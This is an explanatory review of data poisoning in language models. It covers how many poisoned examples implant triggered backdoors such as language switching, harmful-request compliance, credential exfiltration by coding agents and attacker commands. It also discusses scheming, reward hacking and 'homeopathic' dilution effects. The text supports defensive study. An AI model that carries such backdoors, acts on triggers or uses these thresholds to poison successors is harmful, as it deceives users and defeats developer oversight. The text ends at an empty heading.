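# Small-scale data poisoning of continually fine-tuned language models

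## Poisoned data, triggers and models that keep training

Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are at risk whenever their training includes text from outside. Some also keep training after release, on records of what their users and agents do. A poisoner who makes a model misbehave all the time will probably get caught quickly. A poisoner can instead aim for a behavior that appears only on certain inputs, which ordinary testing can easily miss.

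### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the standard procedure. Take a piece of text, look up the probability the model gave to each token that really did come next, and average the negative logarithms. The result is the loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.20, the loss on that token is −ln 0.20, or 1.61; at 0.25 it would be 1.39. An optimizer then works out which way each weight would have to move to bring the loss down, and moves all of them a small step:

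$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss on the current batch of examples, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the step size. Developers use optimizers that refine this rule, but the principle is the same. The rule applies to an attacker's examples in the same way as to any others.

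Language models are usually trained in stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a much smaller set of prompts. In the third, learning from feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. Researchers have planted hidden behaviors at all three stages.

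### Changing the weights or keeping notes

A deployed model can also use experience without training. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run on frozen weights because repeated updates are costly and complex. Such an agent stores what it retains in a file or database, and the software around the model copies relevant entries into the prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that external stores are also preferred because people can inspect them, whereas a fact in the weights is hard to find and delete.

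In continual fine-tuning, the developer repeatedly collects records from the deployed model, turns them into training examples, updates the weights and releases the new version. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a skill stored in the weights needs no lookup and may carry over to cases beyond the one it was learned from. It also notes that a single record becomes much harder to trace, expire or delete once training has spread its effect across the weights.

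If a malicious user gets one false entry into a memory file, the operator can find the entry, see when it was added and delete it. Once a model has been trained on the entry, deleting it no longer removes its effect on the weights. The operator can either restore an earlier copy of the weights, which loses everything the model has learned since, or retrain without the entry, which requires knowing which entry it was.

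### Backdoors, and three ways to score them

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be any feature of the input, such as a phrase, a name, a date, a topic or a file path. In some of their experiments for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless backdoor. They taught a partly trained model from Pythia, an open family of research models, to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. In outline, each poisoned example is a text that switches to German after the phrase, so next-token training teaches the model to do the same.

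Three metrics measure how well such a backdoor works. Suppose a tester gives the model 300 English prompts. The first hundred contain the trigger phrase, and the model continues in German on 97 of them, so the attack success rate is 97%. The next hundred do not contain it, and the model stays in English on 99, so the clean accuracy is 99%. The last hundred contain a phrase that resembles the trigger without matching it, and the model stays in English on 60, so the near-trigger accuracy is 60%.

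An attacker wants all three to be high. The third is the least obvious, but it is a good indication of how stealthy the attack is. At 60%, the model has learned a loose rule for when to switch to German, and sooner or later ordinary users will get German replies by accident and complain. In the attacks they checked, Souly and colleagues found that the switch was precise and that the model behaved normally without the trigger.

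### Measuring how far a model has moved

All three scores require the tester to know the trigger. Someone who doesn't know it can still ask how much an update changed the model overall, and a common measure for that is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). In words: take the outputs that the new model produces, ask how much more probable each one is under the new model than under the old, take the logarithm, and average. In the form that Zeng and colleagues give, with P for the new model's probabilities and Q for the old model's:

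$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The sum is over every possible output *a*. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Take a prompt with two possible outcomes, an answer in English or an answer in German. The old model answers in English 99% of the time and in German 1%. After an update the split is 90 to 10. Then

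$$0.90 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.99} + 0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.01} = -0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 \text{ nats.}$$

The order of the two models matters, since swapping them gives 0.071. If the update had fully reversed the old model's probabilities, to 99% German, the divergence on this prompt would be 4.50 nats. A real model assigns probabilities to far more than two outcomes (Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens), but the calculation has the same form.

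A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment, and a vetted checkpoint is one that has passed safety review. In an update stream, the vetted checkpoint is the fixed reference that any such comparison needs. It supplies the Q in the formula and is also the version to restore if something goes wrong. Average drift is the divergence between the updated model and the vetted checkpoint, averaged over typical inputs.

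*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI systems, recommends that developers sign their checkpoints cryptographically so that nobody can swap in different weights unnoticed. Signing doesn't protect against a poisoned example that enters through the regular training run, because the developer will sign the resulting checkpoint too.

### Attackers, insiders and accidents

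A backdoor is a kind of conditional behavior, which is anything a model does only on certain inputs. Conditional behavior has three sources, one of which doesn't involve an attacker.

An outside attacker does not control the training, but can publish web pages or code and hope that a developer collects them and that they survive filtering. This has worked at least once. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1 and let users get past the model's safety rules.

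An insider is more likely to succeed than an outsider, because most fine-tuning data is private and an employee who can reach it can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies expect attacks to come from the web and so vet this data less strictly than web text. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also lists misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. An AI system that writes or selects training data for its successors would have much the same access as an insider.

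Continual training blurs this division. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that if a developer trains a model on user feedback, an attacker with no internal access could prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate them highly. An outsider could then influence a stage of training that otherwise requires an employee's credentials.

The third source is ordinary data that happens to pair a context with a behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several cases in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts was meant to teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of those prompts asked when a famous person had invented something they hadn't, and the example answers corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to associate this question format with denial. When asked when Benjamin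 Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. Murray and colleagues then trained models with fewer of these examples, or with true attributions added in the same format, and the false denials became rarer, which is good evidence that the examples were the cause. In another case, 220 prompts about the model's own identity, out of 940,000 prompts, were enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

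Commercial products have the same problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so responses under that setting averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. The cause was a training reward for playful style that favored creature metaphors. The habit was not confined to the Nerdy setting, though, and as mentions increased under it, they increased by almost the same proportion without it.

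Fine-tuning can also tie harmful behavior to a condition by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, some in ways unrelated to recipes. The researchers chose the harmful data, but they never trained the model to misbehave in conversations about fishing.

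The model's behavior alone is sometimes not enough to distinguish these sources. A test can reveal a conditional behavior without showing whether anyone put it there, or who did. Answering that usually requires the training data.

### Backdoors and scheming

A backdoored model is easy to confuse with a scheming one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition: the model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the current training episode, and perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later.

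A backdoored model that switches to German after a certain phrase has no plan and no idea that anyone is watching. It has learned what tends to follow that phrase, just as it has learned what tends to follow "once upon a time". Like a scheming model, it behaves normally in ordinary tests, but the schemer does so because it thinks it is being tested, while the backdoored model does so because the tests don't contain the trigger. If a tester happened to include the phrase, the model would switch to German. Backdoors are therefore the easier problem in principle, although the number of phrases a tester might have to try is enormous.

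*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies models that someone has deliberately and secretly trained to serve a particular person or organization along two scales. The first runs from responding only to a narrow trigger to constantly looking for opportunities to act, and the second from taking a single fixed action to doing whatever the model judges most useful. A simple backdoor sits at the narrow end of both scales, while a loyalty at the far end of both would closely resemble scheming on someone else's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same poisoning method could produce either, depending on how capable the model is, and they judge that current models are not yet capable enough for the far end.

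### The percentage assumption

A dataset's poison count is the number of poisoned examples it contains, and its poison rate is their share of all examples. Until recently, work on pretraining used the rate. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could control 0.1% of the training data.

This choice made the largest models look safest, because it implied that no attacker could write enough text to poison them. Larger models train on more text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each weight. By that rule, a model with 600 million weights needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion. An attacker who must supply 0.1% of that text would have to write 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. At 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, that is about 7,000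 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. For Llama 3 it would be nearly nine million. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, also considers such volumes of poisoned text unrealistic.

The same reasoning would imply that a service updating its model on ten million conversations a week could safely ignore 250 malicious ones, which make up 0.0025% of the total.

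But the earlier experiments could not show that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed rate also meant a fixed number. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, and 250 were enough at every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

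## How many poisoned examples it takes

The 250-document result comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch. They gave these models a cruder backdoor than the switch to German, one that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure gibberish right after pretraining, but can measure a behavior such as writing vulnerable code only after fine-tuning.

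### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds.

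The researchers scored the attack by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.20, the text has a perplexity of 5. Random tokens score far higher. Each model continued 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. At a gap of 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

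The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack still worked on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

In Anthropic's plots of the training runs, the two largest models began producing the backdoor's gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 probably fell just short of the number needed. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. In the runs with 250 documents, it also ended with the weakest effect, a gap of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. The paper's title describes the number needed as "near-constant", which is fair, but the larger models look slightly easier to poison.

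The larger models also read more clean text, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this faster learning could have hidden any dilution by the extra clean text.

Runs that kept the model size fixed provide better evidence. In the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, quadrupling the clean text barely changed how many poisoned documents it took to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues then continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples taught it to switch to German. Attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, even though the poison rates varied fiftyfold.

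The tests also covered Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. With the learning rate held fixed, about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on.

### Fine-tuning

A continual fine-tuning stream starts from a finished model, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to it. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The training data had three ingredients:

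- harmful requests with the trigger, each with a compliant answer (the poison)
- harmful requests without the trigger, each with a refusal
- ordinary, harmless instructions with helpful answers

The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers repeated each setting five times. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

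The researchers always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, so all the extra clean data in the larger datasets consisted of harmless instructions. The result shows that unrelated clean data offers little protection, but the researchers didn't test the effect of adding thousands more refusals.

Souly and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and in all three the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, the largest dataset would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 of them. Cost limited the researchers to one or two runs per setting at that size, so the exact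 threshold there is uncertain, but this uncertainty is very unlikely to account for such a large difference.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its service trains models, so the researchers could not tell whether the model's size, the training method or the learning rate caused the difference.

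Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also found a threshold in this range, with a different kind of poison. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, their poisoned examples were harmful requests that contained a trigger and were answered only with "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With about 50 or more poisoned examples, the models almost always answered triggered requests with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they went on to produce harmful content. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" at around 50 examples, but it stopped there and produced nothing harmful.

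Tan and colleagues also tried training data in which every request was harmless. The threshold for "Sure" then rose to about 150, and the smaller Llama model's rate of harmful answers reached only about 20%. So even within one experimental set-up, changing the content of the examples can triple the number an attacker needs.

### A curve fitted to the Llama results

Souly and colleagues summarized the Llama experiments in a formula, which they found by letting a program search through many possible equations for a simple one that matched the data:

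$$\text{success} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. The 0.86 in front caps the attack's success rate, which never quite reached 100% in the fit. The other 0.86 controls how quickly dilution stops mattering, because each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent on *n* by 14%. When the exponent is close to zero, *n* raised to that power is close to 1 for any dataset size.

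Take 20 poisoned examples. Then 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, success is 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.049), or 61%. With 100,000 examples it is 49%. The same calculation for other counts gives:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

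Clean data dilutes the poison when there are very few poisoned examples. With 10 poisoned examples, making the dataset 100 times larger cuts the success rate by almost two thirds. With 50, it has almost no effect.

The formula can also be solved for the number of extra poisoned examples needed to offset more clean data. This number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only between three and four more poisoned examples. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives about five more for the same increase, and the one for Pythia has no term for dataset size.

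The Llama formula is a compact description of the experiments, and its logarithms should not be taken as a law of training. Under the formula, moving from 100,000 examples to the ten million conversations a week in the service example would add only about two to the required number of poisoned examples. But ten million is a hundred times the largest amount of data used to fit the curve, and Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the formula even for smaller changes. Many functions look alike over the range they tested, and the search can lead to a different equation if a few data points are added or removed, or if the program may use different mathematical operations.

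### What does change the number

The learning rate, the step size η in the update rule, has a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues varied it sixteenfold while fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples. The switch to German needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at the highest. Llama showed the same pattern.

Updating a model gently therefore makes it harder to poison, but probably also slows the intended learning. A count such as 250 poisoned examples is also hard to interpret without knowing the training settings.

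The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how they are distributed across batches. The optimizer takes one step per batch, based on the average over all the examples in it, so fifty poisoned examples influence one step if they share a batch and fifty steps if each is in a different batch. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues made 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch poisoned, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when that share was higher. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior, but they did not test this directly. In runs trained only on poisoned examples, four steps were enough, but at 1,024 examples per batch, those steps used about 4,100 poisoned examples.

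An attacker who supplies a small number of examples to a large, shuffled dataset doesn't have this problem. In a dataset of 100,000 examples with batches of 32, as in the largest Llama runs, 250 poisoned examples would land on average once every 12 or 13 batches. Nearly every one would get a step of its own. (The order matters as well, and poison that arrives all at the start or all at the end of training has different effects.)

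Some of the largest differences come from the trigger and the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested eight triggers on the same Llama model with the same share of poisoned data. One trigger raised the share of answers naming the attacker's chosen brand by about 6 percentage points over a clean model, and another raised it by 97. Phrases that looked out of place in the conversation tended to work best. When Fu and colleagues used the same trigger on 21 models, the average increase across four target names ranged from less than 1 point to about 82.

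### Studies that report a rate

Fu and colleagues are also the main source for the opposite view, that success depends on the poison rate. They worked on learning from feedback, and their poisoned pairs of answers rewarded the model for mentioning a particular company, politician or topic when the trigger was present. They varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8B and one of the brands, the fitted line is

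$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where *f* is how often the triggered model mentions the brand and *r* is the poison rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The line predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, and 4.5% at 3%.

The line fits most of the models and names well, but it can't show whether the rate or the count of poisoned examples matters. Fu and colleagues drew every point from one dataset of fixed size, so the count rose with the rate, as in the earlier pretraining work. A graph with the count on the horizontal axis would have the same shape. Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier fine-tuning studies they reviewed, including PoisonBench, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data in a way that would separate the effects of rate and count.

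The same objection applies to two other often-cited figures. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rando and Tramèr needed to alter roughly 4% of the feedback data to poison a model trained by reinforcement learning. It also reports that 0.5% was enough with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a second model.

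Pathmanathan and colleagues used a dataset of 42,537 pairs, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs and 4% about 1,700. Because there was again only one dataset, the study can't show whether 212 pairs would have worked in a larger one. The low figure also required an attacker with unusual access. The researchers first trained a model on the clean data and used it to select the most influential pairs to poison. GPT-4 then scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs gave a score of 3.42 after five passes through the data, while randomly chosen pairs gave 2.26 at that rate and needed 4% to reach 3.43. An outsider would struggle to make that selection, because the most influential pairs differed between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models tested.

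These studies suggest that it takes more poisoned examples to corrupt a model that learns from feedback than one that learns by imitation, but they do not show that the poisoning rate matters. About 1,700 randomly chosen pairs is many times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. This may be partly because training from feedback penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a weaker penalty made the model easier to poison. They also used a learning rate less than a third of the one in the Llama experiments, and other parts of the set-up differed too. None of these studies kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while varying the number of clean ones over a hundredfold range, which would be the obvious way to test whether the poisoning rate matters.

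There is one kind of poisoning where the rate clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining text without using any trigger and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Under standard smoothness assumptions, *a* should be 2, so that doubling the rate would quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and much of the paper is a mathematical account of how that can happen.

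Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do because they were studying the model's overall quality. Their result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean data, which is harder when the dataset is larger. A backdoor only has to change what the model does after the trigger, and the trigger rarely appears in the clean data.

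### Harder behaviors need more

Writing gibberish and switching languages are easy behaviors for a model to learn. Souly and colleagues (2025) left open whether more complex behaviors, such as an agent taking a malicious action in a particular context, need more poisoned examples. Two studies from the fall of 2026 tested such agents, and 250 poisoned examples were too few in both.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to work as a software agent that secretly sends the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reaches a certain year. They trained 161 versions, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests. By that measure, it was never installed with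 fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and installation became common from about 1,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not. The claim about number is convincing, because with around 750 poisoned examples the attack could fail even when they made up 49% of the data. A high share is clearly not enough by itself.

The second half is weaker, because success in their runs also rose with poison's share of the data. Poisoning installed the backdoor in 2 of the 47 runs where that share was below 25%, in 40 of the 90 runs between 25% and 55%, and in 21 of the 24 runs above 55%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments, so runs with a lot of poison usually had a high share of it too. These runs therefore can't rule out that a much larger clean dataset would raise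 the threshold for this behavior.

Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed and finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Any single number for how many poisoned examples it takes is therefore an average over runs that can turn out very differently.

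Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack in which they poisoned only the pretraining data. They then put the models through three stages of clean fine-tuning to turn them into command-line agents, and tested whether the agents would run an attacker's command. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command.

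With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a certain kind of file path, but on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. When the documents presented the behavior in a different style, with the same file-path trigger and the same share of the data, the rate was 3.2%.

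Souly and colleagues measured gibberish immediately after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured a more complicated action after extensive clean training. Either difference could explain the higher count, so it should not be read as a failed replication of the 250-document result.

The new results don't settle the dispute between count and rate either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-weight model. Dilution might explain the gap, since the larger model was trained on two and a half times as much text, but the gap could also be noise. The attack on the larger model worked slightly better with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, which adding poison should not cause. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, since they could afford only one run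 for each of these settings. Even with three runs at the 0.1% rate, results for the same model and trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

### Larger models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the 2026 experiments that varied the number of poisoned examples for agents used models with up to 4 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo may be larger, but OpenAI has not published its size, and both it and Llama 3.1 are several generations old. When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it said it was unclear how far the pattern would hold as models grow.

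The evidence on model size is mixed, but little of it suggests that larger models are safer. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Those experiments used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights, with one to four runs per setting. Fu and colleagues found no consistent pattern when models learned from feedback. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family.

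Hu and colleagues found the clearest trend with model size. In their main experiments, they trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Because the count and rate of poisoned examples were the same, the difference must come from the models or from chance. The models ranked in the same order with both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take a larger pretraining budget than theirs.

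## Why clean data does not dilute the effect, and can strengthen it

Clean examples dilute poisoned ones only if training on them pushes the same weights in the opposite direction. When a backdoor depends on a rare trigger, most clean examples hardly do this, because they don't contain the trigger.

### What a rare trigger does to the gradient

A very small model makes the point exactly. Suppose a model chooses between English and German by adding up a few features of the prompt, each multiplied by a weight, and turning the total into a probability *p* of answering in German. One feature, *x*, is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. With the standard loss, the gradient for the trigger's weight *w* is

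$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x$$

where *y* is 1 if the training example has a German answer and 0 if it has an English one. In an ordinary English conversation *x* is 0, so the gradient is 0 and *w* stays where it was. A million such conversations would leave it there too. In a poisoned example *x* and *y* are both 1, and the optimizer raises *w* by η(1 − *p*) divided by the batch size. The total push on *w* depends on how many poisoned examples there are, and the number of clean ones doesn't enter directly.

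Clean conversations affect *w* indirectly by teaching the model to answer in English by default. This keeps *p* low, so 1 − *p* stays large and each poisoned example changes *w* more. If the poisoned examples had no trigger, every clean example would counteract them, which is consistent with Halder and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on the poison rate.

This account is still a hypothesis for real language models. No single weight is reserved for the trigger, and training on clean text also changes weights that the model uses to recognize the trigger. The account predicts the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found, but they did not measure gradients, so their results can't confirm it.

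Mathematical work on simple classifiers supports the idea that rarity helps an attacker. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a trigger of a given size works best when it moves inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches a similar result for a class of linear models, where the best direction is the one along which the data varies least.

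The small model above had a trigger feature from the start, but a neural network has to learn one. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a case in which the model learns this feature. The model is a single neuron that adds up its inputs and has one squared term. The attacker takes a share π of the data points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in some direction, and gives them the other class's label.

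After training on clean data alone, the squared term has a coefficient of zero. Poisoning makes the coefficient nonzero, which in effect turns the term into a trigger detector. The detector's influence on triggered inputs grows as πα⁴, while the trigger's influence in a purely linear model grows only as πα². To offset a hundredfold cut in the poison rate, an attacker must therefore make the trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model with the detector. Overall clean accuracy barely changes because, to a first approximation, the poison moves the two clean classes by opposite amounts, which cancel out.

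Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts in language models, but it only partly explains them. In their formula, the trigger strength an attacker needs still depends on the poison rate. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and a hundred times more clean data, the trigger must be 3.2 times stronger, whereas Souly and colleagues never had to strengthen theirs. Seddik and Seddik tested the theory only on synthetic data and small image tasks.

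### Poison that works only when diluted

In these results, adding clean data is at worst a minor obstacle for an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the attack fails without clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait isn't visible in them. The researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. The user had the same first name in every request, and that name served as the trigger. The researchers kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued similar lists for users with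 other names or no name, without the instruction about German.

They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. After training on only 5,000 poisoned lists, the model never answered in German. After training on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when the prompt contained another name or none. Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

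More data also means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues tested whether the extra steps explained the effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and the model still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4% German answers, which were about as common with names the model had never seen in training. The researchers ran this control only for the two ends of the curve, but it is enough to rule out extra steps as the main cause.

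The effect also requires the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from every example, poisoned and clean, the share of answers in German fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

Three further experiments don't rely on subliminal learning:

- **Bird names.** The poison was 600 requests for a bird species, each answered with an obsolete name from a book of 1838. The clean examples gave names from the same book that are still in use. On general questions with the trigger name, Qwen3-8B answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time without clean examples and 71.9% with 20,000 of them.
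- **Reward hacking.** The poison was answers that gamed a stated grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for this. The clean examples were normal answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time after training on poison alone and 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, both measured under the special prompt. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.
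- **Handwritten digits.** The poison was images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labeled as 7. A small image classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. With 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched 0s to 4s added, it mistook 60.5%.

The bird-name rates are probably too high, since the AI model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from related runs that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others still contained archaic fragments, which appeared only with the trigger name. The check for extra steps is also weaker here, because the comparison run changed the number of poisoned examples too. That run had the same total number of examples and steps but only 100 poisoned examples, and it reached 7.7% on Gemma, which shows that steps alone aren't enough.

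The other two experiments avoid this problem because every run took the same number of steps. In the reward-hacking experiment, every training set had 970 examples, and a mixture containing 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect than 970 poisoned examples alone. In the digit experiment, the network saw each poisoned image about 38 times without the extra clean digits and only about 8 times with them.

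The digits also show most clearly what clean data changes. A classifier trained without unpatched 0s to 4s labeled 83.5% of them as 7 in the tests. It had learned to label those digits as 7 and had largely ignored the patch. Adding clean 0s to 4s contradicted that rule, which left the patch as the only feature that could explain the wrong labels. Adding 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead didn't have this effect, because they don't show whether an unpatched 3 is a 7.

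### A regression model of the effect

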